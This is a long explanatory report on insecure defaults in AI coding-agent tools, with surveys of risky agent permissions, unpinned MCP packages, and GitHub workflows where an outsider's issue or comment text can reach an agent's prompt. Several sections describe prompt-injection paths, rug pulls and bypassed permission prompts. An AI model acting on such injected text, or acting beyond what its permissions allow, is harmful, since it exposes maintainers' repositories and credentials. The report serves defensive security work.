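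LangChain tightened its defaults in December 2025 after the discovery of CVE-2025-68664, a flaw that let text influenced by an outsider pass for one of LangChain's own saved objects when a program loaded it. Besides fixing the bug, LangChain restricted which objects it loads by default and stopped reading secrets from environment variables unless the developer asks for it. Most developers benefit from these limits without having to turn them on.

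AutoGen, an agent framework from Microsoft, began running code written by its agents in a Docker container by default in version 0.2.8, released in January 2024. A developer who wants the code to run directly on the computer has to set `use_docker` to false.

Developers must accept the danger before they can use LangChain's option for running code, and the code may then run with all of the program's access. AutoGen runs code in a Docker container by default, so the agent can do its ordinary work with less access. A developer who doesn't have Docker may turn this protection off, but AutoGen's default is still better for most people because they can use the main feature without loosening any restrictions. The container doesn't give complete protection if the developer gives it the project's keys or access to the whole disk.

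### Does an alarming name deter people?

An option with "dangerous" in its name is hard to set by accident, and a reviewer can find it with a simple search. Someone who copied the line from a tutorial can also see from the name that there is a risk to look up. These are advantages over a name such as `use_docker`, which doesn't indicate what turning it off would expose.

There is little evidence that names such as `DANGEROUSLY_OMIT_AUTH` change behaviour. An open-source MCP project had set that option, which removes Inspector's token, and later removed the setting as a security fix. Many projects copied Anthropic's issue-sorting workflow, including an option marked as risky, and developers often start Claude Code in `bypassPermissions` mode. These cases show that the names don't stop everyone, but anyone a name did deter would leave no record.

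Alarming names also become less effective as warnings when people need the options for ordinary work. Inspector's official container image sets `DANGEROUSLY_BIND_ALL_INTERFACES` because the container couldn't receive connections otherwise. A LangChain user has to allow "dangerous" loading even for an index they saved themselves a minute earlier. A developer who has set such an option several times without harm may stop noticing the warning. A vendor could test this by giving the same option a plain name for some new users and an alarming one for others. Until someone does, it makes sense to rely on the default for protection and use alarming names to help reviewers.

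### Unpinned MCP packages

Many local MCP servers are packages that the agent tool downloads and starts through a launcher, such as npx for JavaScript or uvx for Python. If the configuration gives only the package's name, the launcher selects the version, often the newest one, so the program that runs can change even when the developer's configuration doesn't.

Suppose a developer reviews version 1.4.2 of a package on Monday and adds its name to the configuration. On Tuesday, an attacker steals the maintainer's publishing key and releases 1.4.3. The next time the developer opens the agent tool, it may download and start 1.4.3 without any configuration change for anyone to review. Launchers also keep downloaded copies, so a colleague with the same configuration may still be running 1.4.2, which makes the problem harder to diagnose.

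Pinning the package to exactly 1.4.2 prevents that substitution. Pinning an earlier version of Cline would also have kept the unauthorised release off users' machines. However, a pin only controls the version of the package it names.

| What can change or go wrong | Does pinning the package help? | What else helps |
| :- | :- | :- |
| The package's next release | Yes | Reviewing the release before updating the pin |
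| Other packages that it depends on | Often not | A lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency |
| A Git tag or container label that now points to different content | No, if the pin uses that tag or label | A commit hash or content digest, which identifies the content itself |
| A remote MCP server's code or tools | No | Approving the tools again when they change |
| Files that the program downloads while running | No | Limiting network access |
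| A flaw already in the pinned version | No | Updating promptly after a fix |

Remote servers are the most important exception to version pinning, because their configuration contains only the server's address. The operator can change a tool's description or behaviour after the user has agreed to it, which security researchers call a rug pull. A user who needs stability has to choose an operator they trust or run their own copy of the server.

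Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* analysed more than 19,000 repositories of MCP servers and estimated that between 3.1% and 8.6% contain exploitable vulnerabilities. Pinning a version delays fixes for such flaws, so it is worth doing only with regularly scheduled updates or a service that automatically proposes updates for a person to review.

### Setup checklist

The problems that let a stranger run commands on a server come first. They are the most serious because an attacker can exploit them without waiting for a bad package update.

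1. Keep any service that can run commands, read private data or use stored keys off the public internet. Listen on 127.0.0.1 and use an SSH tunnel or private network for remote access. If strangers could already reach the service without logging in, replace every key it held.
2. Check every published container port. Name 127.0.0.1 as the host address unless other machines need access, then try to connect from another device. A firewall on the host doesn't always block ports that Docker publishes, so reading its rules isn't enough.
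3. Require a password or token for HTTP services, even local ones. Turn off automatic login on shared servers. If there is a reverse proxy, confirm that a request through it still has to authenticate.
4. Install versions with the safer defaults, and remove old options that restore the previous behaviour. For MCP servers built with a custom web server, ask the developer whether the server checks the site name in each request.
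5. Run agent-written code in a container that has no keys or personal files. Load saved data in formats such as pickle only when the team created the file and nobody else could have changed it.
6. Search code and configuration for words such as "dangerous", "unsafe" and "omit". Record why each option is on and who needs it. Check plainly named options too, because the most consequential one may be an address or `use_docker`.
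7. Pin MCP packages to exact versions, use lockfiles or content digests where possible, and set a date to review updates.
8. Shut down test and demonstration servers when the work ends.

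## Measuring risky settings in public repositories

Internet scans can find agent servers, but they don't show which permissions a developer gave an agent or which MCP packages a team uses. Those settings are in files, many of them in public repositories, where researchers can count them.

The resulting percentages are hard to compare. In January 2026, the security company UpGuard reported that 22.2% of the settings files it collected let Claude Code delete files without asking. In September, Kapner and colleagues at the software company Red Hat reported that 15.4% of the agent setups they studied had an unpinned MCP package or a broad permission granted in advance. The Red Hat team counted repositories, while UpGuard counted files that developers normally keep private.

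### From a line in a file to its effect

A scan can establish that a repository declares a setting. A researcher has to read the vendor's documentation for a particular version of the tool to learn what the setting means, and run the tool to learn what it does, because another setting may override the declaration or nobody may use the file at all. Kapner and colleagues scanned files and read documentation but didn't run any of the setups.

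Current versions of Claude Code ignore project settings that tell it to start in `bypassPermissions` mode. The same setting, found in a public repository, can therefore be harmless for one developer and dangerous for another who hasn't updated. Setting auto mode in a project file also has no effect, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Repository files can also understate the danger, because they don't include permissions that developers keep in their personal settings or choose when they start the tool. Padilla, who tested live MCP servers, notes that large studies of web encryption and email authentication have repeatedly found deployments that differ from what documentation or source code would suggest.

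### Six decisions behind a percentage

| Decision | What to ask |
| :- | :- |
| Sampling | How did the researchers find the files, and which files could their search not find? |
| Unit of count | Does each count stand for a person, a file, a repository or an alert? Do copies count separately? |
| Detection rule | What exact text produces a finding? |
| Meaning | What does the tool do with that text, and in which version? |
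| Human checking | Who checked the findings, and did anyone look for missed ones? |
| Denominator | Could everything in the total have had the setting? |

Public repositories are hard to sample. Yan (2026) notes in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* that GitHub's code search returns at most 1,000 results per query, ranked by relevance. Searching by file name also misses many applications. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) reports that 85.2% of the applications it covers keep their list of MCP servers in a file, but only 30.7% of those applications use the most common file name, `mcp.json`. A search for that name alone would find about 26% of all the applications covered.

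Copied files also affect the count. Madatha (2026), in *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, compared files from 10,008 repositories and found that 18.75% were exact copies of a file in another repository. Adjusting for forks lowered the share to 10.1%. Madatha presents this as a finding about agent configuration, but the files consist of 24,436 automated workflows and only 6,145 agent files, so the result is weak evidence of how often people copy agent files in particular.

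A detection rule can also record a setting as absent when it has only failed to detect it. Madatha found declared permission limits in fewer than 1% of agent files, but the detection program gives the same result for a file whose format it doesn't recognise as for a file with no limits. Madatha calls the program fragile and treats the figure as only indicative.

### How the Red Hat team chose its setups

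Kapner and colleagues found 9,295 candidate repositories by searching GitHub's topic labels, project descriptions that mention agent configuration files, thirty curated lists and several plugin marketplaces. They removed 3,065 with no agent components, 1,633 with only written instructions, and 1,322 with a single kind of component and fewer than five skills. Excluding another 104, mostly duplicates, left 3,171 repositories.

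The method favours projects that advertise their agent tooling. A small project that declares one MCP server and nothing else would not be in the sample. The researchers give no margin of error for GitHub as a whole because they didn't sample it at random.

The repositories fall into 2,660 assembled setups, which have at least two kinds of component, and 511 collections, which have at least five skills and nothing else except instructions. Each repository counts once for each kind of finding, however many times the finding occurs in it.

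| Declaration | Setups | Share of all 2,660 setups | Share of setups with the relevant component |
| :- | -: | -: | :- |
| MCP package with no fixed version | 260 | 9.8% | 24.5% of the 1,063 with MCP configuration |
| Broad permission to run commands | 67 | 2.5% | 12.6% of the 533 with hooks or settings |
| Broad tool approval inside a skill | 101 | 3.8% | 5.1% of the 1,988 with skills |
| Any of the three | 409 | 15.4% | |

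The first three rows add up to 428 because some setups have more than one of these declarations. In Claude Code, the approval inside a skill lasts only until the user's next message, and any rules that deny an action or require asking the user still apply.

The scanner also looked for missing descriptions and formatting errors in skills and in the files that define helper agents. Counting these problems raises the total to 475 setups (17.9%), but this isn't a security rate, since a skill with a missing description may only work less well in some tools.

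### The same 260 setups as three percentages

The 260 setups with unpinned packages are 9.8% of all setups, 24.5% of setups with MCP configuration, and 8.2% of all 3,171 repositories.

Among setups that declare an MCP server, 24.5% leave the version open. This is the relevant figure for a vendor studying how people declare servers, because it excludes the 1,597 setups that had no server to pin. Across the whole sample the share is 9.8%, which is more useful to someone estimating how many setups need correcting.

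The 8.2% figure is the least useful because its total includes 511 skill collections, which by definition have no MCP configuration. Including them lowers the rate without making anything safer. For the same reason, finding no unpinned packages in collections doesn't show that they are better at pinning.

The choice of denominator can also create or hide a difference between groups. Broad tool approvals appear in 3.8% of all setups and 3.7% of collections. Every collection has skills, but many setups don't. Among setups with skills, the rate is 5.1%.

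### The mistake that two programs shared

To check their scanner, Kapner and colleagues wrote a second program that downloaded the flagged repositories again and applied the same rules. It confirmed 8,435 (98.7%) of the 8,547 findings for which it produced a definite result, but some of the confirmed findings were wrong.

They concerned `find`, a standard program that searches for files and can also delete the files it finds or run another program on them. Both of the team's programs therefore counted a blanket permission for `find` as permission to run anything.

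According to Anthropic's documentation, a blanket permission for `find` in Claude Code doesn't automatically approve forms of the command that delete files or run other programs, and the prompt for such a command may offer only one-time approval. After reading this, Kapner and colleagues removed 62 findings, 36 from settings files and 26 from skills, and 15 setups dropped out of the overall count.

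The second program could catch a coding error in the scanner, but not a false assumption about Claude Code that the team had built into both programs. A better test would be to install the relevant version of Claude Code on a disposable machine, grant the permission, and check whether the tool still prompts for approval. The team recommends that scanners include tests for each version and each documented exception.

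UpGuard interpreted `find` in the same way, describing it as letting the agent run any other command. It was the second most common permission in UpGuard's sample, present in 29.0% of files. If Claude Code already made the exception when UpGuard collected its data, about 5,400 files had a much less dangerous permission than UpGuard described. The Red Hat team consulted the documentation eight months later, so the tool may have changed in between.

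Yan also found errors in a table of Claude Code's built-in controls, which Yan had made before sorting any rules. A later comparison with the documentation showed that one entry was backwards, another was imprecise and one control was missing. Yan checked that none of these errors would have changed a result and published them alongside the original table.

### What the agreement figures measure

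Some findings need judgement because, for example, an unpinned package in a test file or a template may never run. Kapner and colleagues grouped the findings into 744 pairs of a repository and a rule. They considered 586 pairs clear and had an AI model decide the other 158. One author then reviewed the findings by hand.

The author's verdicts matched the earlier labels in 93.3% of the 743 pairs that could be compared. Agreement was 70.7% for the 157 pairs whose labels came from the model. This implies that the author agreed with the labels on about 582 of the 586 clear pairs, so most of the overall agreement comes from easy cases.

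Raw agreement can also look high by chance when most answers are the same. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The overall κ was 0.76, but it was only 0.23 for the pairs the model decided. At that κ, chance alone would have produced about 62% agreement, so the observed 70.7% is a small improvement. The reviewer had also worked on the study, which could have biased the verdicts towards the study's labels.

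The weak agreement hardly affects the headline figure. The share of setups with at least one finding of any kind would have been 17.8% if the team had rejected every disputed finding and 18.3% if it had accepted them all. The choice of rules affected this share much more.

| Stage of the analysis | Setups flagged | Share |
| :- | -: | -: |
| All 31 candidate rules | 678 | 25.5% |
| The six rules the team kept | 503 | 18.9% |
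| After correcting the reading of `find` | 488 | 18.3% |
| After reviewing the context | 475 | 17.9% |

The team kept a rule only if the second program could decide at least 50 of its findings, the two programs agreed on at least 97% of those, and at least 80% of the rule's repository pairs survived review. These are sensible conditions for a reliable count, but the minimum of 50 could exclude a rule for a rare and dangerous setting.

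Two rules outside the main results show why the team was selective, since both raised false alarms. One flagged a third of all setups for referring to missing files, but 42 of 112 sampled alerts concerned files that the agent was supposed to create. The other looked for components that might together send credentials to an outside service. It flagged six repositories, and all six were false alarms. Five were using a key with the service that had issued it. In the sixth, the scanner had mistaken code that counts tokens, the units of text a model processes, for code that reads login tokens.

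Yan's study had stronger human checking. It measured what share of the security rules that developers write in `CLAUDE.md` files correspond to a control that Claude Code can enforce. Two security practitioners labelled the same 180 passages without seeing each other's answers or the model's. Of the 115 passages that both considered security rules, they agreed on 111 about whether a control existed (κ = 0.89). The estimate still ranged from about 4% to 16%, depending on how completely a control had to cover the written rule, and the practitioners' agreement does not establish which definition is right.

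### Tracing a stranger's text to a prompt

For automated workflows, Wang and colleagues asked whether an outsider's text could reach an AI model and influence what happened next. No single setting answers this, because the text may pass through several steps of a workflow first. In May 2026, they described a program called TaintAWI that traces it:

1. It marks every value that an outsider can write, such as an issue's title.
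2. It follows those values through the workflow's variables, steps and jobs.
3. It records a path if a value reaches the prompt of an agent that can act. It also follows the model's output, and records a path if a later step uses that output to change something.
4. It discards the path if a check prevents outsiders from starting the run.

To do this, the program needs a list of which inputs of each action become part of a prompt. The researchers gathered 1,033 actions, almost all from the AI category of GitHub's marketplace, and had a model classify their inputs and outputs. Two authors checked 100 of these records and agreed with 95.9% of the entries.

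The 21 actions with a caller check are 2.0% of the 1,033 total, but 301 of the 1,033 don't use a language model. The actions also vary widely in popularity, and maintainers tend to choose the popular ones. An action picked at random probably lacks a caller check, but up to 5,704 of the 13,392 workflows in the study (43%) use claude-code-action or codex-action, which both have one.

TaintAWI found a path for outsiders' text in 881 workflows. An effective check blocked it in 362 of them, and 335 of those relied at least partly on a check built into the action. TaintAWI reported the remaining 519. The researchers reviewed every report and confirmed that an outsider who can open issues, propose changes or post comments could exploit 496 of the reported workflows (95.6%) under the study's assumptions. They did not find that anyone had exploited them.

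The 496 cases are 3.7% of the workflows, but this average hides large differences between actions.

| Action | Workflows using it | Confirmed cases | Share |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| claude-code-action | 5,212 | 13 | 0.2% |
| codex-action | 492 | 14 | 2.8% |
| run-gemini-cli | 244 | 31 | 12.7% |
| ai-inference | 795 | 393 | 49.4% |

The two actions with caller checks have the lowest rates, as one would expect if the checks work. But people use the actions for different jobs. GitHub's ai-inference only returns text, so the danger comes from later steps that rely on that text. Because the trace begins with values named in the workflow file, it would probably miss comments that an agent fetches on its own.

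Copying also inflates the number of cases. Of the 519 reports, 93 came from an old version of a single GitHub template, which GitHub corrected in February 2026. All 93 count toward an estimate of how many projects are exposed, but together they are closer to one case when estimating how often people make this mistake independently.

### What maintainers said

Of the 496 confirmed cases, 153 were already publicly known and still unfixed, and 343 were new. Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 of the new cases, in repositories that had at least one star (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark) or a record of a successful workflow run. The other 156 were in repositories with neither, and many of those may be abandoned experiments in which the agent has never run.

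Of the 187 priority cases, 102 were in repositories with no private way to report a security problem, so the researchers first asked the maintainers to set one up. They formally reported the other 85. By the time they published, they had received 26 replies, and maintainers had accepted or fixed 24 of the cases.

That is 92% of the replies but only 13% of the priority cases. The 92% figure is good evidence that the reports made sense to people who knew the projects. It is weaker evidence about the projects that didn't respond, since maintainers who disagreed or had stopped using the workflow had little reason to write back.

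### Why counts of the same action differ

Wiz reports that more than 12,000 public workflows use claude-code-action and more than 1,000 use run-gemini-cli. Wang and colleagues counted 5,212 and 244.

Wang and colleagues excluded forks, which often contain the same workflow as the original project. GitHub cuts off long lists of results, so they split large searches into smaller ones, though some results may still have been cut off. Their searches for all the actions produced 14,223 matches in 14,174 files. They then downloaded the repositories and kept only the workflows that called an AI action directly, which left 13,392.

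Wiz doesn't explain how it counted. It may have included forks or searched later, when more projects had adopted the actions. Some studies also count calls to an action instead of files, which gives a higher number because one workflow can contain several calls. The gap is about twofold for Anthropic's action and fourfold for Google's, so a single correction factor wouldn't reconcile the two sets of counts.

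Both counts may be accurate for what they measured, but combining them gives a misleading rate. The 31 confirmed cases for run-gemini-cli are 12.7% of the workflows that Wang and colleagues examined. Dividing by Wiz's figure instead would give about 3%, but that would count the additional, unchecked workflows as safe.

### Two surveys by companies that sell related products

UpGuard surveyed 18,470 copies of Claude Code's project-local settings file, which is meant for a developer's own choices. In addition to permissions to delete files, UpGuard found that 14.5% of the copies let the agent run any Python program. Only 1.1% contained a deny rule.

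UpGuard's sample is biased. Anthropic explains that Claude Code typically creates this file when a user first tells it not to ask again about an action, so UpGuard's total leaves out most developers who have never saved an approval. When Claude Code creates the file, it also keeps it out of Git, so the published copies probably come from people who made the file by hand or have an unusual configuration.

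UpGuard's publications use different units for the same result. Its report describes 22.2% of files as "4,101 users", although a developer with five projects can have five files. Its press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), gives the result as a share of developers. Anthropic's usage data confirms that saved permissions are common, but the share of developers who have granted a particular one can't be calculated from UpGuard's files.

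Codacy's *We Scanned 34,266 Repos* has the largest sample but describes it in the least detail. Codacy, which sells tools for checking code, ran a program called AgentLinter on repositories that had the feature enabled. The repositories belong to organisations that use Codacy's service, so they aren't a sample of public GitHub. The program flagged 1,604 repositories, or 4.7%. The title gives the share of organisations with at least one flagged repository, 354 of 1,353, or 26%. An organisation with hundreds of repositories has many more chances to be counted than one with three.

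Codacy doesn't report how many of the 34,266 repositories had any agent files, so readers can't calculate what share of the repositories with agent files were flagged. If 8.45% had them, the share Madatha found in a different sample, only about 2,900 repositories could have been flagged, and the rate among those would be 55%, compared with 4.7% of all the repositories.

Most of the problems AgentLinter found were unrelated to security. It flagged more than 13,000 issues with unclear instructions and nearly 5,000 with instructions that don't tell the agent what to do when something fails. About 1,150 issues concerned security, including 449 dangerous command permissions. Codacy doesn't describe any human check of these alerts.

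Both companies benefit if readers are worried. UpGuard's press release promotes its risk-monitoring product, and Codacy's article ends by inviting readers to run AgentLinter on their own repositories. Their raw counts are still useful, and both companies published enough of them for readers to recalculate the headline figures.

### Missed cases, private code, intent and harm

Checking a scan's findings reveals false alarms but not missed cases. Estimating missed cases requires examining material the scan passed over. Yan had a practitioner read 50 whole files, which contained 95 relevant security rules, and the search had found 63 of them (66.3%). Kapner and colleagues did no such check, so the true number of setups with risky declarations could be well above 409.

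Wang and colleagues looked for cases that their program, TaintAWI, had missed. They ran four other tools on the same workflows and sampled 400 alerts that TaintAWI hadn't raised. Thirteen were real cases. This check can't reveal cases that all five tools missed. They also report that none of the other tools found more than 78 of the 496 confirmed cases, but that comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 came from its reports.

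The risk may be higher or lower in private projects than in public ones. A company may review its configuration more carefully than a hobbyist does, and may enforce managed settings that never appear in a repository. But it may also keep valuable credentials on the machines where its agents run. Agent vendors could publish usage figures that cover private projects, as Anthropic has done for some permission settings, though outsiders can't check them.

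A settings file also doesn't show why someone chose a setting. Permission to run any command is reasonable on a disposable machine with no secrets but risky on a laptop full of customer data, and the line in the file is the same in both cases. The replies that Wang and colleagues received are the closest thing in these surveys to asking people for their reasons.

None of the four surveys measured harm. To connect a setting with actual losses, a researcher would need incident reports that record the configuration at the time, and comparable projects that had the same setting but were not harmed. Published accounts of attacks, such as the one on Cline, provide such incident reports for a handful of cases.

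An organisation that surveys its own repositories can avoid several of these limits. It can list every repository instead of relying on a search, count how many have agent files, and ask the owner of each risky setting why it is there. It can also check which tool versions its developers run and test how those versions handle each setting. For a company with 200 repositories, this might take a few days, and the company would find the result more useful than any percentage from public GitHub.

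## Changing a default after a security report

A vendor may conclude from a survey or a researcher's report that one of its defaults is too permissive. It then has to protect users who never open the settings and avoid breaking the work of those who rely on the current behaviour.

### Six possible responses

The table lists the vendor's options from weakest to strongest.

| Response | Whom it protects | Cost to users | Example |
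| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Document the risk | People who read the documentation and act on it | Reading time | Cursor explains that workspace trust is off |
| Warn | People who take the warning seriously | An interruption | VS Code warns when someone first turns on global auto-approval |
| Require acknowledgement | People who would not knowingly take the risk | Existing code stops working until the developer adds a setting | LangChain loads pickle files only after the developer allows it |
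| Narrow the option | Everyone who uses the option | Some uses need a different setup | OpenAI limited `allow-bots` to one GitHub account |
| Reverse the default | Everyone who keeps the default | People who need the old behaviour must turn it on | Zed opens new folders in restricted mode |
| Remove the option | Everyone who gets the update | Nobody can keep the old behaviour | GitHub withdrew an opt-out for outdated software |

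In the last example, GitHub let workflows keep using Node 20, an old version of the program that runs JavaScript actions, through an option with "unsecure" in its name. GitHub has now ended that option. A temporary option like this gives maintainers time to adapt before it ends.

Adding a safer option without changing the default may achieve little. The developers of Misskey, an open-source social media platform, added an option in 2025 to stop attackers from getting around its limit on login attempts. The option's default was insecure, so operators who didn't change it were still vulnerable. According to CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, a later release fixed the problem by reversing the default.

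A vendor can also change the default for only the most sensitive feature. Filament, a toolkit for building web applications, by default stored files, including exported data that often should have been private, in a publicly readable location. According to a record in the vulnerability database GCVE, exports now switch to private storage if it exists. Developers can still use public storage for other files.

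Removing a risky option is the strongest response to a security report, but it isn't always the safest. If people need the option, some will stay on an old version or write their own replacement without any checks. Removal works best when the vendor already offers a safer way to do the same job.

### GitHub's workflow token and its existing users

A new default is easiest to introduce in a new product. GitHub Agentic Workflows, which became generally available in October 2026, started with read-only access, so the default didn't disrupt existing users. However, InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that the product's protections don't cover custom jobs or write permissions that a maintainer grants directly.

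Millions of people used GitHub's ordinary workflows before GitHub restricted the default permissions of the workflow token. *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* (Houwing, 2026) reports that every workflow originally received a token that could read and write almost everything in its repository, except when a pull request came from a fork. In April 2021, GitHub let administrators choose a read-only default but kept read and write as the standard setting (GitHub, 2021).

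In February 2023, GitHub called that default too permissive and changed it, but only for new accounts. Existing enterprises, organisations and repositories kept their settings.

| Created after the change | Default token |
| :- | :- |
| Enterprise account | Read-only |
| Organisation inside an enterprise | Same as the enterprise |
| Independent organisation | Read-only |
| Repository in an organisation | Same as the organisation |
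| Repository in a personal account | Read-only |

A new repository can still get the old default because it inherits its organisation's setting. BoostSecurity's *Default permissions used on risky events* warns that organisations created before February 2023, including many large companies and important open-source projects, pass read and write access on to every repository they create. An administrator has to change the organisation's setting to stop this.

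The default applies only when a workflow declares no permissions. If a workflow declares some, GitHub sets all the others to none, as *Granite* (2025) explains. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) found that 71.2% of the workflows it analysed declared no permissions, though its figures imply a sample of only about 380 workflows.

Suppose a company that joined GitHub in 2019 has 200 repositories when GitHub makes read-only the default, and creates 50 more afterward. Each repository has one workflow. If 71.2% of the workflows declare no permissions, 178 of the 250 have a token with write access, including about 36 in the new repositories.

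No published study seems to measure how much the 2023 change reduced write access. Four months after the change, GitHub (2023) reported that default settings still gave a significant number of workflows full write access they didn't need. The 71.2% figure doesn't measure the reduction either, because a workflow without a declaration may have either default. Both *Granite* and the study of workflow compliance describe write access as the general default, which had been wrong for new independent accounts for more than two years. A useful measurement would compare repositories created just before and just after the change, and separate new organisations from old ones.

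GitHub had a good reason not to change existing repositories. A workflow that pushes code or updates issues can fail if its token becomes read-only. Even CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that promotes secure defaults, had to plan for this in its own GitHub organisation. *Important Update*, a notice to the organisation's developers, warned that workflows might fail unless they declared the permissions they needed.

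To make the switch easier, GitHub released a tool that monitors a workflow and recommends the minimum permissions it needs. This helps administrators who have decided to switch, but those who never look at the setting keep the old token.

### Later changes reached existing repositories

In late 2025, GitHub began changing defaults for existing users too. In December, it changed which copy of a `pull_request_target` workflow runs. Previously, even after a maintainer fixed a vulnerable workflow on the default branch, an outsider could still run the unfixed version by opening a pull request against an older branch. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025) reports that attackers had exploited this. GitHub now always uses the workflow from the default branch, so maintainers only need to fix it there.

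The next table compares the token with three changes made in 2026. The dates of the first public warnings come from Houwing.

| Change | Time from warning to change | Effect on existing repositories | Remaining opt-out |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Read-only token | No single warning; about three years after general availability | None | An administrator can restore write access |
| Read-only cache for events that outsiders can cause | About two years | Applied to all; some workflows run more slowly | None announced with the change; a separate trusted workflow can save files to the cache |
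| Checkout refuses a fork's code in risky workflows | About five years | Applied unless the workflow names an exact version | An option with "unsafe" in its name |
| Block on `pull_request_target` | About five years | Applies to public repositories without their own event policy | A policy that allows particular workflow files |

By contrast, Anthropic fixed the bot bug in its action four days after RyotaK reported it. The periods aren't strictly comparable, because RyotaK reported the bug privately to Anthropic, while the warnings about GitHub's defaults were general research. But a bug fix rarely disrupts people who use the product as intended, whereas changing a default may disrupt many who depend on it.

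Delaying a change can also leave users exposed to attacks. In December 2024, attackers poisoned the cache of Ultralytics, a popular computer vision library. According to Houwing, the project's release workflow then restored the poisoned cache and built two releases containing a program that mined cryptocurrency. GitHub restricted the cache 18 months later.

The checkout change shows how hard it is to get a safer default to every user. On 16 July 2026, GitHub added the protection to older versions of the action, so workflows that follow a major version received it automatically. Workflows pinned to an exact version need a manual update, and version 1 doesn't get the protection at all, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. Maintainers who followed the usual advice to pin their dependencies therefore had extra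 work to do.

GitHub gave more notice for the block on `pull_request_target`. It first ran the rule in evaluation mode. It also postponed enforcement by a month and scheduled two trial periods of two hours each in November, when affected workflows would fail with an error (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026).

A trial period can alert maintainers who don't read announcements, but four hours is short. A project that receives ten relevant pull requests a day would probably see a failure in that time, but one that receives a single request a week, at a random time, would have only about a 2% chance of seeing one. Small projects are therefore likely to discover the change only after enforcement begins. Longer trials would warn more of them but interrupt more work.

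### When a permissive default counts as a vulnerability

If a researcher reports a permissive default, the vendor may reply that the product works as designed. Whether the default gets a CVE identifier depends on the rules for numbering authorities, the organisations authorised to assign these identifiers. A product's numbering authority is often its vendor.

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, recommend treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities. They note that this can be complicated and give more guidance than the previous version.

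| Situation | What the rules recommend |
| :- | :- |
| The default has surprising or poorly documented security effects | Treat it as a vulnerability |
| The default enables direct exploitation | Treat it as a vulnerability |
| The default is widely known and consistently well documented | The authority may decide that it isn't one |
| An authorised user changed a setting, and the effect is well documented or commonly understood | Normally don't treat it as one |
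| The vendor changed the default to address a vulnerability | Other authorities should agree that it was one |

These recommendations can conflict. Cursor documents that workspace trust is off by default, which supports treating that default as a design choice if it is also widely known. But the default lets a stranger's project run code as soon as a developer opens it, which looks like direct exploitation. Under the rules, an authority that can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort should assign an identifier.

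The rules don't specifically cover example files. A maintainer who copied Anthropic's issue-sorting workflow had technically chosen a documented option that was off by default. The rules would normally not count that as a vulnerability, even though Anthropic wrote the file.

A vendor that is a numbering authority for its own products gets the first chance to decide whether to assign an identifier. If the problem is already public and the vendor refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must make its own judgement and can then direct another authority to assign the identifier. If the problem is still private and the vendor finds no vulnerability, the researcher has to go through a dispute process. Researchers who disagree with a vendor therefore have some incentive to publish early, which may not be best for users.

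Under the rules, an authority can't refuse an identifier solely because a product uses AI. A vendor has to base its argument on how the default behaves and what users know about it.

*CWE-1188*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of weakness types (CWE), covers insecure defaults that the vendor intends an installer or administrator to change. MITRE explains that developers often choose an open default to make a product easy to use, and assume that an administrator will tighten it later. Evidence from older software suggests that many administrators won't change it.

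A CWE entry describes a kind of mistake and doesn't establish whether a particular product contains it, but it can influence vendors. Filament's maintainers cited CWE-1188 as their reason for treating their public default as a vulnerability. CIRCL lists 567 vulnerability records that refer to CWE-1188, so there is plenty of precedent for giving a default an identifier.

CWE-1188 covers insecure defaults that administrators are meant to change, so a vendor that expects most people to keep a permissive default can argue that the entry doesn't apply. This defence seems weak, since such a default affects even more users than one that administrators usually replace.

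Vendors can also reasonably decline some reports. An agent tool has to run commands to be useful, and a researcher can describe almost any such ability as a way to run hostile code. Anthropic draws the line at the trust dialog. If every documented trade-off received an identifier, security teams would have more alerts to sort through and might miss an urgent one.

### What users lose without an advisory

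A dispute over Cursor shows what customers miss when a vendor doesn't publish an advisory. Researchers at Mindgard disclosed that Cursor on Windows could run a program planted in a project's folder. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer said their company's security team had paused its use of Cursor after reading about the disclosure.

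News reports quoted a Cursor spokesperson as saying that the company had addressed the problem on 13 July 2026. A customer could find no advisory, CVE identifier or release note that named a fixed version, and security reviewers often won't accept a news article as proof. A Cursor representative replied with a link to a company statement. The customer then asked whether Cursor had changed the code, as the company's own tests suggested, or was relying on users to turn on workspace trust, as the statement suggested.

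If Cursor changed the code, the company only needs to install the right version; otherwise, an administrator has to enforce workspace trust on every machine. An advisory with version numbers would have made clear which applies.

Companies match their software against lists of CVE numbers, so a silent change to a default, with no CVE number, may never appear in their reports. People who have turned off automatic updates or pinned a version then have no prompt to update. They also won't know whether to look for signs that they were attacked while the old default applied.

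A vendor can meet most of these needs by publishing an advisory that lists the affected versions and the new default, even if the advisory also states that the vendor considers the old behaviour a design choice. Google's advisory on folder trust in Gemini CLI included versions, likely breakage and instructions for trusted and untrusted input. If Cursor had provided similar information, customers could have made their decision without waiting for the company to settle whether the old default was a vulnerability.

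### Legal duties and official guidance

The EU's 2024 Cyber Resilience Act makes secure defaults a legal duty for many products. As adopted, its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess a product's risks and, where applicable, supply it with a secure default configuration that users can restore. A manufacturer and a business customer may agree otherwise for a tailor-made product.

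The Act would normally cover an editor or command-line agent that a company supplies commercially in the EU. It does not cover open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and it generally covers a hosted service only if the service forms part of a product. Many agent tools combine a downloaded program with a hosted model, so vendors will need to check which parts are covered.

The Act has no rule on whether an agent may run commands without asking or access the network by default, but a vendor has to justify such choices in its risk assessment. A permissive mode inside a tight sandbox should be easier to defend than the same mode with access to everything on a laptop. Existing users are also a problem under the Act, because products on the market before the main date are mostly exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them.

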